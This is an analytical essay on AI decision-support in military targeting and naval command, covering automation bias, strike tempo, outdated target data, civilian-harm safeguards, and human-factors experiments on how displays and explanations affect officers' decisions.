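A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more attention than that, because planners had probably prepared many of them long before the war and many people can review targets at once. But Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for checking that a target is legitimate. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has presented the same pace as an achievement. He says in International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* that the force did more than twice as much per day as in earlier operations, with significantly fewer analysts. If half as many analysts handled twice as many strikes, each target would get a quarter of the attention.

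Feldstein also thinks that leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress towards winning. By July the U.S. commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking U.S. forces and the few oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Software that ranks targets one at a time cannot estimate how the war will develop after a thousand of them have been struck.

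The opposing view is that such tools could protect civilians if militaries asked for it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the U.S. government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". An AI tool that copies current procedures can make that mistake faster. But Lewis thinks the main risk depends on whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not on whether a human or a machine decides. He said militaries rarely request features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

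This is partly persuasive, because software could have caught the reported error at Minab. A program can flag every target whose latest confirmation is more than, say, a year old. If it flags 50 of 1,000 targets and each takes 20 minutes to re-check, ten analysts can finish in an hour and 40 minutes. That is a very small delay on the first day of a war that the attacker has planned.

However, CNN's sources describe alerts that people could ignore. A stronger design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until an analyst has checked a recent image, and would record the name of any officer who waives this step. That would probably annoy commanders in a hurry, and they would need an exception for targets that are about to fire. There seems to be little public evidence on whether a tool like this has reduced civilian deaths in a war. Lewis notes that a military can't tell whether its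 AI tools are helping if it doesn't assess the effects of the operations that use them.

### What a lawful decision needs

For the fuel pier beside the ferry terminal, the information that a commander needs could fit on one screen:

| Information | For the fuel pier | Duty it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Age and source of the data | Naval use: port survey, 2019. Latest photograph: 40 days old | Distinction |
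| Expected civilian presence | Up to 200 people when a ferry docks at 07:40 or 18:10, about 5 at other times of day, none at night | Proportionality |
| Not checked | Whether warships still use the pier, and whether the ferry timetable has changed | Distinction and precautions |
| Less harmful alternatives | Strike at 03:00, or hit the pumping station inland | Precautions |

The age has to be counted from the date of the observation. If a clerk copied the 2019 survey into a new database last week, a program that reads only the date of the entry will treat the information as a week old. The source matters because three records from the same survey are one piece of evidence.

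Outdated labels are particularly dangerous for places like schools. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school, a house or a place of worship is in military use must presume that it isn't. A database that keeps a "military" label until somebody removes it reverses that presumption. Similarly, a naval transport that was sold two years ago and now carries passengers could still be labelled "military". Software could instead let such labels expire and show the object as "unconfirmed" until somebody checks it again.

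An estimate of civilian presence is more useful as a range by time of day than as an average, because the range shows when waiting could reduce harm to civilians. The estimate should also include its source, whether observation or a general assumption about ports. An assumption that nobody works at night, for example, may be wrong in a country at war.

The program can fill in the third row only if it can identify what it should have checked. The row needs an entry even when the answer is "unknown", as with the missing weather data in DASH-2. As The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues, analysts have to know when to question a machine's recommendation, and a list of unchecked facts gives them a place to start.

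The program produces alternatives only if somebody tells it to look for them. If it is set to maximise damage or speed, it has no basis for suggesting a delay until 03:00. The staff can ask it for the option that puts the pier out of use with the least civilian harm, and for that option's military disadvantages. If the option means waiting nine hours, during which one warship might refuel, the commander can weigh that against the harm to the ferry. If the program compared only different missiles, the display should make this clear so that the commander knows nobody has considered waiting.

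## Experiments on what commanders need to see

A screen like the one for the fuel pier is worth having only if it improves the officer's decision. Researchers can test this by giving people a machine's recommendation, varying the information that comes with it, and counting how often they decide well. Some information helped people catch a wrong recommendation, but some mainly made them more confident. In one maritime experiment, people who got a recommendation with no supporting information did worse than people who got no recommendation.

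### Trusting a machine more, and trusting it when it is right

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An officer may follow wrong advice despite having better information, for example by sending a frigate to refuel at a port that has just reported its pumps broken. Or the officer may miss something because the machine did not report it, such as an unlit boat. People can also reject good advice. Researchers call this underreliance, and they call accepting too much advice overreliance.

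Many studies ask participants how much they trust a system and count a higher rating as a success. The table shows why that can mislead, using three imaginary officers who each receive 100 recommendations. In this example, officers always find a good answer when they reject wrong advice, but never when they reject right advice.

| Officer | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Good decisions if 80 recommendations are right | Good decisions if 40 are right |
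|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 70% | 70% | 62 | 46 |
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 74 | 42 |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 86 | 78 |

A display that makes wary officers trusting helps if the software is usually right and does harm if it is usually wrong. Discerning officers do best in both cases. To test whether a display makes officers discerning, an experiment has to include some wrong advice and record how they respond to it.

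### Redirecting a cruise missile

The U.S. Navy designed a new version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that could change target in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, so when a new target appeared, someone would have to decide quickly which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend the missile.

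Their participants were 64 engineering students, who had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. Each student solved two problems on paper, using a table that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to divert each one. In one of the problems, the table also had shaded circles that ranked three candidate missiles, from black for the best fit to white for a poor one. For half of the students this ranking was wrong, because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account. (A warning that another target will probably appear soon is the kind of information Cummings and Guerlain have in mind.)

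Students decided significantly faster with the circles, and just as fast when the ranking was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that they did not stop to think when the circles conflicted with the intelligence. Overall, the circles had no significant effect on accuracy, but students with a wrong ranking chose the wrong missile more often than students with a correct one.

That looks like automation bias, although the experiment doesn't quite prove it. The awkward intelligence may have made the problem harder for everyone, so the best test would compare students given wrong advice with students given the same intelligence but no advice. Cummings and Guerlain don't report that comparison. They also used a statistical test meant for pairs of answers from the same person, but different students saw the right and wrong rankings, so their reported significance level is doubtful.

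Sarter and Schroeder tested how advice affected pilots who had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse than pilots with none. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should use status displays unless the advice is perfectly reliable. The designers of the post-Vincennes display had also favoured status displays.

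In Cummings and Guerlain's next prototype, software would find the missiles that had enough fuel and the right warhead, a tedious search that follows fixed rules, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. This loses the time that the circles saved. That seems reasonable for a weapon that costs about a million dollars and may hit the wrong building, at least until someone tests a better form of advice.

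### Showing what the machine took into account

A black circle showed the students that the algorithm strongly favoured a missile, but not why. The algorithm used the time to impact, the priorities of missiles and targets, and how long each missile could loiter. If the display had listed these factors, a student might have noticed that the intelligence was not among them.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions in eight because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

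Every participant used three versions of the display. The simplest showed the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also included its predictions and how uncertain they were. As the display showed more, participants chose better plans and trusted the agent more. Their workload and response times did not increase. But the third version contained everything in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether showing uncertainty would have helped without the reasons.

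### Should the coast guard go?

Reasons worked less well in a larger experiment with maritime scenarios. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, recruited 290 people online and analysed the answers of the 280 who had paid attention. Each person saw eight situations in which a vessel might be fishing illegally or hiding something. A map showed the vessel's path, three ports, prohibited areas and areas under surveillance. Participants estimated how likely the vessel was to be going to each port, and whether the coast guard should intercept it.

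The experiment had four groups of about 70 people. One group had only the map. The second also had the software's predictions, and the third had the main evidence for those predictions as well. The fourth had all of this plus counterfactuals, which described what the vessel would have done if it had been pursuing a different goal.

The software picked out the main evidence with a measure called weight of evidence:

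$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

Here $e$ is something the vessel did, $h$ is the explanation the software favours, and $h'$ is an alternative. Suppose that 40 per cent of vessels with something to hide switch off their tracking signal near a prohibited area, but only 5 per cent of other vessels lose it there. The ratio is 8, so a lost signal multiplies the odds of concealment by 8. An action that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. The software answers "why?" by showing the action with the highest weight, and "why not?" by showing the action that counts most against the alternative.

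The bare predictions made people worse at judging the vessel's destination than people who had only the map. The two kinds of explanation then had different effects on that judgement:

| Compared with bare predictions | Evidence | Evidence and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the software was wrong | More | No clear difference |
| Errors when the software was right | No clear difference | Fewer |
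| Time taken | Longer | Longer |
| Trust in the software | No clear difference | Higher |

Seeing the evidence for a wrong prediction made people more likely to answer incorrectly. A program that has reached the wrong conclusion can still find the action that best supports it, and a reader who sees only that action has more reason to agree. Counterfactuals gave people something to check against the map. One participant who had them noticed that the software had reported with certainty that a vessel had entered a prohibited area, when the vessel had been avoiding one.

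These results seem to conflict with the unmanned vehicle experiment, in which reasons helped. The most likely explanation is that those participants had information the agent lacked, so they could tell from its reasons what it had missed. In the maritime task, the participants and the software had the same path on the same map to work from, and the evidence had been chosen to fit the prediction. An officer checking a plan probably benefits more from a list of what the program considered than from its best argument for the plan.

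Even the full explanations mostly made up for accuracy that people had lost by seeing the predictions. People who had them were clearly more accurate than people with predictions alone, but there was only weak evidence that they were more accurate than people with no software. A navy that compared only explained and unexplained advice would not learn whether either was better than having no software.

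The four groups did equally well at deciding whether to send the coast guard, the decision with real consequences, and neither the predictions nor the explanations improved it. The people who saw counterfactuals still rated the software as more reliable and safer. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the task may have overloaded people or failed to hold their attention.

It may also matter that evidence about a vessel doesn't determine how sure anyone has to be before acting. If missing an illegal vessel is four times as bad as a wasted trip, the coast guard should go whenever the chance of illegal activity is above 20 per cent. If the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. One participant recommended interception because the software's estimate of an intention to hide was "above 50 percent", a threshold that person chose. A real watch officer would need a superior to set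 the threshold.

Both kinds of explanation cost time. People who spent longer also tended to judge the destination slightly better, though the link was weak.

One proposed way to limit this burden is to vary the amount of explanation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and the people who supervise them from shore. It proposes a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. This could prevent overload, but people tend to be busiest just before an important decision, so a display that shortened its explanations then would have to keep the contrary evidence and cut other material.

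### Ranges of outcomes, rejected plans and old data

In the convoy example, Plan A did better on average, but Plan B had the better worst case. Pfaff, Drury and colleagues studied choices of this kind in *Supporting Complex Decision Making Through Option Awareness* (2013). Option awareness means knowing how the options compare across many possible futures, as well as knowing the current situation. Their tasks came from emergency response, where someone must decide how many vehicles to send to an incident before knowing how bad it will get. Software simulated each option under many conditions and drew the spread of results as a box plot, which marks the middle of the range and its extremes.

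People who saw these box plots chose the more robust option more often and were more confident in their choices. Their confidence had some basis here, because their choices had improved. But the improvement is measured against the simulation, so if the model of the fire or the convoy is wrong, people who see box plots will choose the wrong option more consistently.

It is less clear whether people decide better when they can see the plans that the software ranked lower, though they do ask for them. Fouse, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning*, tested a program that plans how to launch drones from containers on merchant ships and recover them on other ships. Like Grasso and colleagues' counter-piracy planner, it offers several plans with different trade-offs and leaves the choice to the user.

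Twenty-two people tried two ways of viewing the plans. One was a list with a map and details for each plan, and the other showed the plans' numbers side by side for quick comparison. The list was easier to use, scoring 8.3 out of 10 against 7.5 for the comparison view. People were somewhat more confident that they had judged the plans accurately when they used the comparison view, though that difference could be chance. Participants wanted to pick out the best two or three plans and then compare those in depth. They generally preferred whichever view they had used second.

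These results are opinions about a display. Fouse and colleagues did not measure whether anyone chose a better plan. They charted answers to 13 statements, and only one of the differences they report passes the usual test of significance. If the 13 comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one such result would be roughly even. The request for a short list is still believable because it fits the arithmetic of checking plans after the DASH experiments.

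The effect of the data's age has been tested least, even though reports on both the Minab strike and the limits of satellite links mention outdated information. Ockerman (2012) describes a 2007 Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study that varied how timely, consistent and relevant the data were in a simulated long-range strike. The study used one team of six people in different roles. Its results may reflect how those six people happened to work together, so they cannot show how commanders in general respond to old data.

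Researchers could run a better test fairly easily by giving 100 officers the same recommendation to send a frigate after a ship, and telling half of them that the ship's position was ten minutes old and the other half that it was two hours old. If both groups accepted the plan equally often, printing the age on the screen would not be enough, and the display might have to show the growing circle in which the ship could now be.

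### Letting people change the planner's goals

In 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit sought bids for software whose objective function users could adjust. Clare, Cummings and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, with funding from the U.S. Office of Naval Research and a company.

Thirty students and researchers each ran two 20-minute missions where four unmanned vehicles searched an area of land and sea for ten hidden targets. Planning software assigned the vehicles' tasks, and the operator could accept, reject or change its schedule. The five possible goals were covering the area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. Ten people used software with fixed goals, ten could choose one goal at a time, and ten could choose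 any combination. In one of the missions, the rules of engagement changed every five minutes.

Overall, the three groups did about equally well at covering area, finding and tracking targets, and destroying hostile ones. But people who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups. They were also better than the fixed-goal group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They rated their own performance and confidence highest, although they did no better on the main results. Their better grasp of the situation could matter in a longer mission, but this experiment can't show that.

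People who used the single-goal version found more targets in the first five minutes, when their orders were to search. But three of the ten attacked a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the version made no difference, all three offenders would be in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Clare and colleagues think the cause may be constant switching, since these users changed goals about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine them.

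Every attack in the simulator needed the operator's approval, which means that three people approved attacks their orders prohibited. Human approval therefore failed as a safeguard. A planner that treated the current rules of engagement as a fixed limit could have kept the attacks off the schedule. This suggests letting officers adjust goals freely while making the limits harder to change.

Adjustable goals can also appear to make plans worse. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and others in which six people planned missions for unmanned aircraft. The instructions told them to prioritise mission time and target value, and by those measures the best plans came from a version of the tool with fixed goals. The version that gave people the most control got their highest ratings. They explained afterwards that they had also been weighing risk. Plans made with adjustable goals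 scored lower partly because the score left out risk, which a commander might well have weighed too.

Cummings, How and colleagues found a larger benefit from human involvement. In a similar search mission, people who guided a planner for unmanned vehicles improved the system's performance by up to 50 per cent, though that was the best result and not the usual one. This doesn't contradict Clare and colleagues, who measured the value of one extra control rather than the value of having a person there, since all 30 of their participants guided the planner in some way.

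In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three ways of dividing a military planning task between a person and an algorithm, from mostly human to mostly automatic. No arrangement was clearly best on every measure. They advise choosing according to what matters most in the job, such as workload or mission performance.

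The best arrangement may also change when time runs short. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, most of them students, to match Tomahawk missiles on several ships with missions, which outnumbered the missiles. Participants could match them by hand or press a button for an automatic plan, which always obeyed the fixed limits but was usually not the best possible.

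Each person had five minutes. In one of the two trials, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the priority ranking of the missions. The odds that a person made more use of the automatic planner were about twice as high in that trial. Overall performance did not change significantly.

The automatic plan may have prevented a drop in performance under pressure, so participants' greater use of it then isn't necessarily automation bias. Some participants refused to use it because they had heard that its plans were imperfect. Several admitted afterwards that they should have used it once the orders changed, but had been too pressed to think of it. The best result under pressure came from a participant who accepted the machine's plan as good enough and then improved one pair of assignments. Crews could practise that routine, since people easily forget a feature they have never used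 in a hurry.

### How far students can stand in for commanders

The missile experiments used students, and the coast guard experiment used people from an online panel. Only one of the 30 people who directed the unmanned vehicles had served in the military. Clare and colleagues defend their choice of participants by citing an earlier test with the same simulator, in which military experience made no difference to performance or workload. But the simulator was designed so that a beginner could learn it in 45 minutes, so naval expertise had little opportunity to affect the results.

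Experience matters more in jobs that take years to learn. Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, studied the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where veteran sailors replanned aircraft movements without a computer's help. The veterans' rules of thumb often produced better plans than an optimisation program, though they were also more cautious. A veteran who rejects the program's plan may therefore be right, while a student who rejects it usually has less experience to judge it by. The same level of trust in the program could be too low for a student but about right for a veteran.

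However, training does not eliminate automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. The students' results are probably a fair guide to the kinds of mistake officers will make, but not to how often they will make them.

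Participants in laboratory experiments also see far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. The agent in the unmanned vehicle experiment was wrong three times in eight, and half of the students in the missile experiment got a wrong ranking. If 97 per cent of a tool's plans are viable, as with the best tool in DASH-3, an officer has a 40 per cent chance of seeing 30 plans in a row without a faulty one. After such a run, the officer has good reason to trust the tool but little practice in catching its mistakes. The students saw the ranked circles on only one problem, so their experiment could not measure trust that builds up over months.

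The form of the advice has also changed since these experiments, whose participants saw a shaded circle, a percentage or a sentence built from a template. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph for a bad plan and answer the officer's objections. In the coast guard experiment, a single piece of supporting evidence increased errors when the software was wrong. A well-argued paragraph could plausibly do more harm, but the experiment did not test that. The DASH experiments used serving military staff and newer tools, but the Air Force has not published how the information on the screen affected their choices. There seems to be little public research on how serving naval officers judge a language model's plans under controlled conditions.

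### What naval officers ask for

Some of the clearest requirements come from opinion articles, which are evidence of what people with naval experience want but not of what works. CIMSEC's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* (September 2025) argues that AI can help a fleet headquarters with threat detection, targeting and resource allocation only if operators trust its outputs. It says that trust comes from transparency, reliability and thorough training. In the coast guard experiment, however, the version people trusted most did not improve the decision to intercept, so a headquarters should measure decisions as well as trust.

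Babick wrote *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* from the point of view of a destroyer's executive officer (XO), the second-in-command, who is responsible for training the crew. Babick is a retired naval officer who now works for EdgeRunner, the company behind the WarClaw assistant. The article's main demand is that AI run on the ship's own hardware with no outside connection. This suits EdgeRunner's business, but it is also sensible for a ship that may lose its satellite link.

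Babick wants watch officers to ask what data led to a recommendation, how confident the system is, and "What was excluded from the analysis?" Most of the uses Babick describes are routine, such as spotting patterns in maintenance records, summarising logs and finding the right procedure during a fire, but the same questions would apply equally well to a program that proposes courses of action. The question about what was excluded has the best support from the experiments, because it would have exposed the missing intelligence in the missile problem. A confidence figure has less support, since the coast guard software gave a probability of 100 per cent for something that had not happened.

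Babick also holds the officer who accepts a recommendation fully responsible for the outcome. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats accountability as a problem for the designer too. The two positions are compatible, because a captain can remain responsible for a decision while the navy holds a designer to account for a screen that hid information the captain needed.

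The laboratory work largely leaves out two of Babick's concerns, fatigue and dependence. A destroyer's crew may work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, while the students took part for an hour or two. On dependence, Babick argues that satellite navigation eroded the fleet's skill in navigating by the stars within a generation, and expects AI to erode more skills, faster. Before a ship takes on a tool, the XO should therefore ask what the crew would do by hand if it failed, whether they have practised that, and whether they still have the necessary knowledge. Babick also wants the tool to fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice".

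A ship could use an ordinary exercise to test how well its crew copes with losing the course-of-action tool. The organisers would switch the tool off without warning halfway through a watch, record how long the crew took to notice, and compare the crew's next ten decisions with those of a crew that had worked without the tool from the start. If the crew that lost the tool did worse, it would need more practice without the tool before relying on it at sea.
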